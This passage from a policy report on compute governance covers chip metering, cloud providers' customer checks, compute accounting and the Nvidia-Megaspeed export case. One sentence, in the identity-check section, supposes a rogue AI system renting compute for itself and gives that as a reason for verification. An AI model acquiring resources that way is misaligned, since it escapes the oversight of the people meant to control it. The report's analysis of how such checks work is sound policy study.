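Lawmakers moved the act and two other export control measures into the annual defence bill in July 2026, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the three measures needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, although leaders had not released the final text by 4 December.

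The March version covers only chips in foreign countries. It would help BIS enforce export controls, but it would give a regulator no information about an American developer training a model in Texas.

### Functions built into the chip

A meter could show whether a chip is in use, which location checks cannot do. H100s already have counters that record how many operations they perform and how much data they exchange with other chips, and Ansari considers adapting these the cheapest way to build a meter. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's built-in software could tamper with them. They would therefore suit a regulator overseeing cooperative domestic companies better than one trying to catch companies that cheat.

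Ansari compares two more secure designs. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. If a block's allowance runs out before it receives a new cryptographically signed licence, the block disables part of the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to withstand physical attack. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it can monitor everything that goes in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip down.

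The same hardware that meters a chip could also restrict it. In one proposal, a GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. Intel already does something similar commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

No security design would stop every attacker, and Ansari argues that none has to. To deter a company or criminal group, a design needs to make cheating cost more than compliance. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing this to thousands, one at a time, would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find traces of the work. Ansari worries more that a government could insert a hidden weakness during manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

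Time is a more immediate problem. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that the US and its allies could lose their hold on chip manufacturing by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are rough, but they leave little room for delay, and if the pessimistic estimate is right, meters would arrive too late.

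Chips already in use would also lack meters. Suppose metered chips went on sale when the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, and the total then tripled every year. After two years the older chips would make up only a ninth of the total, but those 20 million, less any that had worn out, would still be enough for up to 200 month-long runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Tracking chips and disabling them remotely can also cause political problems. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that it could do both, and that this threatened its sales in China. Nvidia denies that its products have backdoors. Other governments may also dislike depending on chips that the US government could switch off. Designers could make a shutdown require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

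American companies may object too. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) cite Apple's 2016 fight against an FBI demand for help unlocking a terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the court could rule, so the case never settled whether a government could compel such help. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio recommend that on-chip software collect very little, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and that it not collect training data.

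### What a chip is computing

Even with a complete registry, verified locations and a reliable meter in every chip, a regulator would not know whether the chips in a building had trained one large model or many small ones. Records of the traffic between chips would help, because chips training the same model exchange a lot of data, but the regulator might still be unable to tell a chatbot from a recommender system. It would also not know who had rented the chips unless the cloud company told it.

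Ansari describes a scheme by Shavit in which chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights and record a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would later ask the developer for a full account of the training run and check it against the fingerprints from a sample of chips. This could show that the developer had trained the model as it described. Ansari thinks the idea still requires research, and Shavit acknowledges that nobody has yet made such a check both efficient and provably secure.

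Even a perfect version of Shavit's scheme would not remove the need to test the model for dangerous abilities. The scheme also depends on the developer's account of the training run, so a regulator would have to deal with the developer to learn what the chips had computed.

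## What cloud providers can monitor

A cloud company knows which customer is using each of its chips and for how long, while chip makers usually don't. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies to airlines, which governments rely on to keep passenger lists, check passports and refuse to carry some people. The paper proposes four similar roles for compute providers, a term that covers cloud companies and any other firm that supplies computing power on a large scale, including a technology company that supplies its own AI team. These roles are meant to supplement rules for developers, not replace them.

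### Four roles for a provider

A cloud provider's most familiar role is security. A model's weights are on the provider's machines throughout training, so a careless provider could undo the developer's precautions. Providers guard the buildings, keep each customer's work separate and run firewalls, while customers control which of their own staff can log in. Heim and colleagues think this division of labour, done well, stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a government.

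Cloud providers already keep records of who rented which chips and when, so that they can bill customers. These records could help investigators trace a harmful model to the company that trained it, even if that company kept no records of its own. Providers could hold the records until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them, rather than reporting them routinely.

As a verifier, the provider compares what a customer has declared with data from its own equipment, for example when a customer claims to be training several small models rather than one large one.

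The last role is enforcement. A provider can use ordinary tools to suspend an account, reduce its capacity, or withhold chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a training run. But it cannot block one dangerous model and leave the rest of the account running, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data to find the model. It may therefore have to either tolerate the model or shut down the whole account.

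### Checking who the customer is

Verification starts with the customer's identity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that require banks to establish who their customers are. A large customer would supply proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the names, birth dates, nationalities and identity numbers of its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registers and look for warning signs, such as funding from an unclear source or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need.

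These checks expose personal information about owners and directors but nothing about the model. They also fit how providers sell compute on this scale, since a customer placing an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team.

Nobody seems to have measured how often identity checks on cloud customers would catch a false identity. Heim and colleagues call such checks "likely feasible" if the process is rigorous enough. But shell companies have made it harder for the US Treasury to police banks, and AI image generators can now produce convincing photographs of fake identity documents. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that a customer was a real legal entity, partly so that a rogue AI system could not rent compute for itself.

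### Counting the operations

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer's chips have performed. The simplest method is to apply the training-compute formula to the figures on the customer's bill, with an assumed utilisation rate. This doesn't reduce the customer's confidentiality, because the provider already needs those figures to charge for the service. They are also hard for the customer to falsify.

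A provider can measure chip utilisation instead of assuming it. It can read the chips' built-in counters and get further clues from memory traffic, network traffic and electricity use. This is more precise but more intrusive, since detailed activity data could reveal how a customer has engineered its training. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, where they control all the software. The provider still runs the network but probably cannot read the chips' counters without the customer's help.

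Both methods give only an upper limit for any one model. Heim and colleagues say that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. A regulator that used 60,000 chips as its screening threshold would miss some of the runs it wanted to find.

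### Telling training from inference

Cloud providers can try to work out what kind of job the chips are doing, which is called workload classification. A large training run needs little internet traffic and keeps tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data in regular ways. In a cluster that serves the public, the load rises and falls with demand.

| Data | What it helps establish | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
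|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes | Much of it |
| Chip type, number of chips, hours | The most the customer could have computed | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | The likely kind of job and its rough size | Yes | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
| Chip and memory activity inside each server | The same, more precisely | Some providers do | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
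| Code and training data | What the model is and how the customer trained it | No | The provider cannot normally look |

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model. It would run known jobs on each and record their power use and traffic, then use the results to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers renting those set-ups would declare what they planned to do. The provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's result and ask questions if the two disagreed or the result was uncertain. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, cloud companies said they already often collected this kind of data to improve their services.

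The best accuracy figure in the paper is 95%, from a 2022 experiment by Weiss and colleagues on more than 3,000 jobs from MIT's Supercloud system. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifier distinguished ten kinds of model architecture, which is not what a regulator would ask about. In most research of this sort, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, so the jobs were more uniform than a real provider's would be. None of the customers was trying to hide what they were running.

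Even 95% accuracy could be too low. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so roughly five flags in six would be false. Screening by chip count first would greatly reduce the number of errors. If only 40 jobs use enough chips to matter, a 5% error rate means about two mistakes, which the provider's staff could resolve by talking to the customers.

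A customer trying to mislead the classifier could send pointless traffic to the internet, use unusual number formats or leave chips partly idle, all of which waste compute. Making a $100 million training run 20% less efficient would cost about $20 million, which might deter a company but perhaps not a government. Changes in honest customers' methods will also make the classifier less accurate. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates many answers and is then adjusted according to how good they were, so a cluster doing it partly resembles one used for inference.

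Heim and colleagues think that confidential computing might eventually let a provider also check a customer's training data and safety tests. Some processors, including the H100, have a protected area that hides code and data from the provider and can issue a signed statement about what ran there. A customer could use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test without showing anyone the model. Developers have not yet validated the technique for this purpose in ordinary commercial use. For now, providers sell confidential computing because it keeps them from seeing customers' code and data.

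### Metering access instead of banning chips

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme combined identity checks with compute accounting. At the time, US export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them, and some members of Congress wanted to ban the rentals too. Egan and Heim advised against a ban, arguing that rented chips gave the US government more control than exported ones.

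They reason that a seller cannot retrieve an exported chip or limit its use, and a buyer who acquires a few chips at a time can combine them into a large cluster. Rented chips stay in the provider's building, and the provider knows how much each customer has used and can cut off access at any moment. A government could therefore allow a foreign company to rent 500 chips but not 50,000, and change the limit as circumstances changed. A ban might drive customers to providers outside the United States, where American officials would learn nothing about them.

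Under the scheme, the full checks would apply only above a threshold of total compute, which Egan and Heim suggested initially setting around the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached 100% without having passed the identity check. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

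The argument for metering is convincing for chips, but suspending a customer's account cannot undo training that has already happened. A customer who has already downloaded the finished weights keeps them. The early warnings therefore matter more than the suspension, because they come before the model is finished.

Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because they thought most customers would either stay far below the threshold or clearly intend to exceed it from the start. That was reasonable when only a handful of models had cost as much as GPT-4, which they estimated at $50 million. It is less safe now that a carmaker such as Tesla has enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and providers would probably have to examine more customers than the scheme assumed.

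### What American law has required

The US government first tried to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers to combat hackers who rented American servers. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring these checks.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, extended the idea to AI. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. Cloud providers had to report foreign customers who trained models on that scale. Anyone who owned a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and its network connections were faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition excluded collections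 of chips too loosely connected to train one model efficiently.

An H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster needs 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. The 38,000 chips in the earlier calculation fall well short of that, yet they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A register of clusters would therefore have missed some sites capable of training a reportable model, and the government would have depended on developers and cloud providers to report those runs.

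*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), a proposed rule that the Commerce Department published on 29 January 2024, would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening accounts for them. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment and contact details, identify its beneficial owners, and verify this information. They would also have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed and ensure that foreign resellers of their services met the same requirements. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

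The proposal covered every foreign customer of cloud infrastructure, including people on free trials. A committee that advises the president on telecommunications security had criticised such broad checks as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers' competitiveness. But the proposal exempted any customer whose beneficial owners were all American, so it would have revealed nothing about most of the world's leading developers.

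Providers would also have had to judge for themselves whether a foreign customer might be training a model that the rule covered, according to *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. There was still no technical definition of such a model because the rule left it to the Commerce Secretary, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out. Commerce could have restricted a foreign customer who used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, but Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to stop one from training a model that someone might misuse later.

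Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025). That ended the requirements to report clusters and large training runs. Trump's own 2021 order stayed in effect, and a March 2026 notice still listed it among the measures against foreign hackers (Federal Register, 2026). The legal basis for checking foreign customers' identities therefore remains, but the Commerce Department appears to have neither completed nor withdrawn the proposed rule.

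Existing duties come from export controls. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went further, requiring data centres to investigate whether customers who use a lot of compute belong to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

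In January 2025, BIS gave cloud companies guidance on spotting foreign-owned customers who might take a trained model out of the country, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the export category for model weights, so the guidance probably matters less now.

All these export rules concern a customer's nationality and ownership. No federal rule appears to require a cloud company to report an American customer because of how much computing the customer does.

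### A rental that crosses the line

Suppose that the government restored the 10^26 reporting line and applied it to every customer. A company rents 40,000 H100s from one provider for 90 days. Even before the work begins, the provider can calculate the most that the company could do:

40,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26, still above the threshold. The running total would pass 50% of the threshold on day 37, 80% on day 58 and 100% on day 73. A provider that waited until day 73 to alert the regulator would do so with 17 days of the rental left. It would do better to report the contract when the customer signs it.

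By the end of the rental, the provider would know the customer's identity and owners, how many chips it used, and roughly how much computation they performed. If nearly all the chips had exchanged data in a steady pattern for ten weeks, with little internet traffic, the provider could also infer that the customer had probably trained one large model.

The bill alone would not establish that. According to Egan and Heim, developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because researchers try out many versions first. A rental of 1.2 × 10^26 operations might therefore have produced a final model trained with only 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The provider could tell the difference if it had monitored the traffic between chips, since experiments tend to run on smaller groups of chips, and these groups don't communicate with one another.

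The provider's figure can also be too low, because it would leave out earlier training if the company started from a model that someone had trained elsewhere. The provider also would not know whether the training data included genetic sequences from viruses, whether the model could break into computer systems, or what safety tests the company had run. It might notice a large file leaving the cluster, but it would not know who received the weights. The regulator would have the customer's name, the date and the amount of computing used, and would need to question the company about everything else.

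### Customers who use several providers

Banks have long dealt with customers who avoid reporting thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but regulators barely enforced the requirement until 1985, when they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and so did evasion, with some customers splitting their money into smaller transactions. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

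An AI developer could do something similar. The company in the example might rent 40,000 H100s from three providers in turn, for 30 days each, and move a saved copy of the partly trained model from one to the next. At 40% utilisation, each provider would count about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, too few to trigger even the 50% warning, although the three rentals together would total 1.2 × 10^26.

A stricter counting method would catch this split. If each provider assumed that the chips had run at their peak speed, it would record about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, and all three would send a report. But the company could then use four providers, and the stricter method would also produce more reports about customers who had never come near the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the rate of computation as well as the total, so that a provider would notice a customer computing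 fast enough to cross the threshold within a few months, even if the customer left after one.

They also argue that splitting becomes impractical if the line is just above the largest existing models. The next generation would need about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten suitable providers to stay below the line at each. This is right for a run of 10^27 operations, but a run of 1.2 × 10^26 needs only two providers. The need to find many providers therefore makes evasion difficult at the frontier but much less so for developers just above the line, who will become more numerous if the forecasts of model counts are correct.

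Pooled reporting would deal with split rentals more directly. Each provider would send its large customers' identities and computing totals to one body, which would add them up. Providers would have to report customers well below the legal threshold. To catch a run of 10^26 operations divided equally among five providers, each would need to report every customer that reaches 2 × 10^25, which 10,000 H100s can do in about two months. The reports would therefore also cover banks, carmakers and other companies with no frontier model.

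To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues propose that providers could report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But when a customer splits a training run across several providers, no single provider has such grounds, because each rental looks lawful by itself. Pooling providers' records would reveal the split run only if reporting were routine, and some customers will object to that. Foreign customers in particular may fear that American intelligence agencies would obtain the records. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

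Cryptography could limit how much the providers reveal to each other. Using private set intersection, two companies can find the names that appear on both of their customer lists without disclosing the rest. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict even this, since the providers are competitors. They are somewhat encouraged by the US antitrust authorities' view that companies may share information about cyber threats, but recommend official guidance or legislation to settle the question. Sending the records to a government agency instead of to rivals would probably raise fewer antitrust problems, but would not reassure customers who distrust the government.

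If the company rented through three subsidiaries, the agency would also have to recognise them as one customer. It could match them by their beneficial owners, provided that the identity checks had found the right people. The agency could add up only the rentals that providers reported to it. If the company spent the middle month with a foreign provider outside the pool, American records would include only two rentals, totalling 8.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

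## Whether chip firms and cloud providers make reliable gatekeepers

Identity checks and pooled records work only if suppliers do their part honestly, even when that means losing a customer. A law that required suppliers to check, report or refuse customers would make them gatekeepers, as banks already are for money laundering. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory of gatekeepers in 1986. Governments use gatekeepers when direct punishment deters too few wrongdoers and the wrongdoers need something a private company provides, such as a bank account or an auditor's signature.

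Gatekeeping works best when the company can detect wrongdoing cheaply, when a customer it turns away cannot easily go elsewhere, and when it loses more by helping a wrongdoer than by refusing one. On purely financial grounds, a company would refuse a suspicious customer only if:

chance of punishment × penalty > profit from the customer

For a large sale, American export law caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction. Suppose that half the price of a shipment of chips is profit. An illegal sale is then profitable on average unless the chance of punishment is above 25%. Criminal charges and bad publicity also deter sellers, so the real threshold is probably lower, but smuggling cases are slow and hard to prove.

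### How AI suppliers measure up

Cloud providers can easily detect how much compute a customer uses, but not whether the customer's model is dangerous, so they would make better gatekeepers for rules about compute use than for rules about harm. Chip designers can easily vet the first buyer of their chips, but they can see much less of where the chips go after a resale.

Whether a rejected customer can go elsewhere depends on the supplier. A chip designer that TSMC turns away has almost nowhere to go for advanced manufacturing. Nvidia's position looks nearly as strong, but it sells mainly through other companies, so its refusal has little effect if a server maker still has stock to sell. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* said these partners "help us ensure" that sales comply with export rules. A cloud customer who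 wants 100,000 connected chips has few choices, while one who wants 5,000 can try dozens of neoclouds.

Refusing a customer can also be very expensive. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's IPO filing. A neocloud in that position might not survive losing its main customer, and it may have borrowed heavily to buy its chips. A hyperscaler could absorb the loss more easily, though a developer as large as Anthropic pays its suppliers billions of dollars a year.

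### What banks' experience suggests

American banks have to verify their customers, report large cash transactions, and file a suspicious activity report when a transaction may involve a crime. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them about this work in 2017. The banks spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people on it. Their systems produced about 16 million alerts, which led them to file more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of those reports.

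That comes to about $3,750 per report, or roughly $94,000 for each report that led to a follow-up. These figures probably overstate the waste, because the spending also paid for customer checks and cash reports, the institute was campaigning for lighter rules, and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of personnel at six law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations.

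The reports help investigators, but they don't seem to stop much money laundering. In 2011, after decades of gatekeeping, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Seizures are an incomplete measure because they don't count the criminals whom the checks deterred.

Banks also have a reason to report too much, because regulators punish them for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for sending a useless report. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this "crying wolf" problem in 2007. If the fine for a missed report is high enough, a bank does best by reporting every customer it has the slightest doubt about. Investigators then cannot tell which customers actually worried the bank. Takáts concluded that higher fines could leave the government with less information,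 and suggested charging banks a fee for each report.

Compute providers could avoid much of this if the law required them to report every rental above a fixed size. At the end of 2025, the chips outside the five leading developers could have supported at most 99 month-long training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, so providers would have filed fewer than 1,200 automatic reports a year on customers other than those five. Lowering the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, to catch customers who split a run between providers, would raise the maximum to about 6,000. By comparison, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

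A duty to report anything suspicious would work much less well. A provider that cannot inspect its customers' models might report every biology company that rents a few hundred chips, to be safe. The duty would also burden small providers more than large ones. The Government Accountability Office found that anti-money-laundering compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest banks it studied and less than 1% at the largest.

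Some banks neglect these duties for years. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume out of automated monitoring for more than six years, while executives tried to keep compliance budgets flat. Compute providers lack the professional examiners and strict reporting laws that banking has had for decades, so it would be optimistic to expect them to do better at the start.

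### Suppliers that build AI or own part of a developer

Cloud providers often own part of the AI developers they would have to report, whereas banks rarely own part of the customers they report. When Microsoft and OpenAI restructured their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. If a report to a regulator delayed a model and reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, Microsoft would lose about $1.35 billion on its shares, plus any lost cloud revenue. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and rent computing power to it.

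An investor also has reasons to be careful, since a disaster caused by the developer's model could wipe out its stake. But this gives the investor more reason to raise a problem privately with the developer than to report it to the government. The developer might then fix the problem, and the regulator would never learn about it.

Suppliers that compete with their customers have the opposite temptation. SpaceX now owns xAI's models and data centres, including Colossus 1, which it rents to Anthropic. If the law let a provider suspend a customer on suspicion alone, SpaceX could interrupt a competitor's work, and even from routine monitoring it might learn something about how that competitor trains models. Fixed thresholds would help here too, because they give the provider less discretion over whom to report.

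The conflict is most serious when a company trains on its own chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about half the compute used by the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and each belongs to a group that owns many chips. The law could still require a report, but the developer would be reporting on itself. TSMC could confirm roughly how many TPUs it had made for Google, and Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to Meta, but neither can tell how much of that hardware was used to train a particular model.

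Nvidia also finances some of the companies that buy its chips. It owns shares in CoreWeave, and in September 2025 it agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Investing might help Nvidia learn how CoreWeave uses its chips, because an investor can demand information that an ordinary seller cannot. But if Nvidia cut off a neocloud it had financed, it would lose money on its investment as well as on chip sales.

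### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). American investigators suspect it diverted some of them to China in breach of export controls. As of 1 December 2026, nobody had announced charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and takes export laws seriously (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

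When Nvidia vetted Megaspeed as a prospective customer about three years ago, Megaspeed had no reported revenue, and its ownership had passed days earlier to what a congressional aide described as an apparent shell company. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told two House committees on 2 December that the review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). The review is the best-documented failure in the case, and it was a failure whether or not Megaspeed smuggled anything. Unclear ownership and unexplained funding are the warning signs that Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to look for, and checking for them takes little effort.

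The government noticed a problem first. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed. Teter testified that he ordered the ban because Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia check its Malaysian sites. Nvidia did not tell the US government about the ban.

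The ban on Megaspeed does not seem to have stopped the company from getting Nvidia chips. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into the country in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Even if the chips were no faster than H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days. Nvidia says its ban is still in place and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements.

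The chips may have come through another seller. Internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed include a July 2025 order for $804 million of GB300 equipment from Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur. The US government has blacklisted Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The order is close in value to the November imports, but Reuters could not establish which orders the sellers had fulfilled, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

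There are also doubts about the information Nvidia gave officials. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If they were all H100s, the uncounted chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. The undercount may have been an innocent mistake, since Nvidia relies on its partners' sales records, but it would still have misled a regulator who used the figure.

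Chips can serve Chinese customers without going to China. Megaspeed's records list a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba as a frequent customer for computing services, and American rules allowed much of this rental until recently. On 23 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, the Alibaba subsidiary and five other companies because of the risk of diversion. Alibaba denies diverting chips and called the decision erroneous (Prokerala's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026)). The restrictions do not establish that any of the companies committed a crime.

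The case raises doubts about using cloud companies as gatekeepers, because Megaspeed is a cloud company. Under a reporting scheme, it would have had to tell a regulator what Alibaba's subsidiary was doing with the chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November 2026 after acknowledging a close personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, the day after President Trump publicly called for his return. Trump said officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, and that the attorney general had confirmed this (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The relationship matters for vetting because employees may hesitate to refuse a customer who is close to their chief executive, though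 nothing made public so far shows that this happened. Teter said he told Huang about the ban "right away", but Huang testified that he was not immediately aware of it.

Nvidia has set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Prosecutors have subpoenaed it as a witness, not a target, according to a source quoted in AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Separately, the Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly examining whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure*, 2026).

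### Making gatekeepers more reliable

One response is strict liability, which makes a company responsible for a violation whether or not it knew about it, so companies no longer benefit from not asking questions. When a congressional aide asked Teter whether he knew of any diversion by Megaspeed, he answered, "I don't think I know that even today." American export law already applies strict liability to many civil violations, such as shipping a controlled chip without a required licence. But a seller that lawfully ships chips to Singapore is not generally liable if the buyer secretly sends them on.

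Extending chip sellers' liability to everything a buyer does later would push them to track their chips, and Nvidia's new location software suggests that they can track more than they have in the past. It might also lead them to refuse small or unfamiliar customers, as banks close the accounts of customers who seem risky. Strict liability would make sense for cloud companies that fail to report a large rental, because they have the size of the rental in their billing records. Liability for harm done by a customer's model would be harder to justify while the provider cannot look inside the model.

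Safe harbours address firms' fear of being sued for reporting customers. American law protects banks from customer lawsuits over suspicious activity reports and forbids them to tell the customer about a report. Cloud providers could need similar protection, since their contracts promise confidentiality. A safe harbour would do little to make a provider report a customer it wants to keep, so it would work better with a duty to report refusals. Banks already have to report some suspicious transactions that a customer only attempted. Under a similar rule, Nvidia would have had to tell the government that Megaspeed had refused it entry. The Commerce Department was already investigating by then, but in another case such a report might be the first warning.

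Audits could catch suppliers that neglect their duties if the auditor is independent. A 2024 investigation led by the board of Supermicro, an American server maker, found no evidence that the company had evaded export controls, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people tied to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro says it was a victim of the scheme. The charges don't prove that the earlier investigation missed anything, but they are a reason not to rely on a company's own finding that it has done nothing wrong.

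Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. The firm may do this well, but Megaspeed chose it and is presumably paying it. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, charge the company, and receive the results directly. The auditor would also need to contact landlords and server makers, because Bloomberg found discrepancies in Nvidia's account by comparing it with information from other companies.

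The government could also collect the records itself. If Nvidia, its server makers and the data centres all had to report their sales and deliveries to one agency, officials could compare the records without waiting for Nvidia to compile a total. A difference of 50,000 chips should show up quickly. This would help catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate misreporting, but the agency would have to protect a great deal of commercially sensitive information.

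Better records will not help if officials are unwilling to act on them. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Public Trust Tracker, Teter emailed the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Senators are concerned that Nvidia influenced the investigation, but the known sequence of events does not establish this. The Justice Department says it is pursuing the criminal case.

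Relying on a few suppliers gives a regulator fewer companies to watch, but each of them is rich, politically connected and difficult to replace. A government can threaten to close a small cloud company that breaks the rules, but a threat to stop Nvidia from selling AI chips would not be credible, because much of the American AI industry depends on them.

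## Whether new clouds and state-backed data centres are eroding the cloud chokepoint

Even honest suppliers would be harder to supervise if there were many more of them. The cloud layer is a chokepoint only while most compute passes through a few firms, and two kinds of newcomer could change that. Neoclouds borrow money to buy AI chips and rent them out. Governments are also funding "sovereign compute", data centres that keep some capacity under their own jurisdiction.

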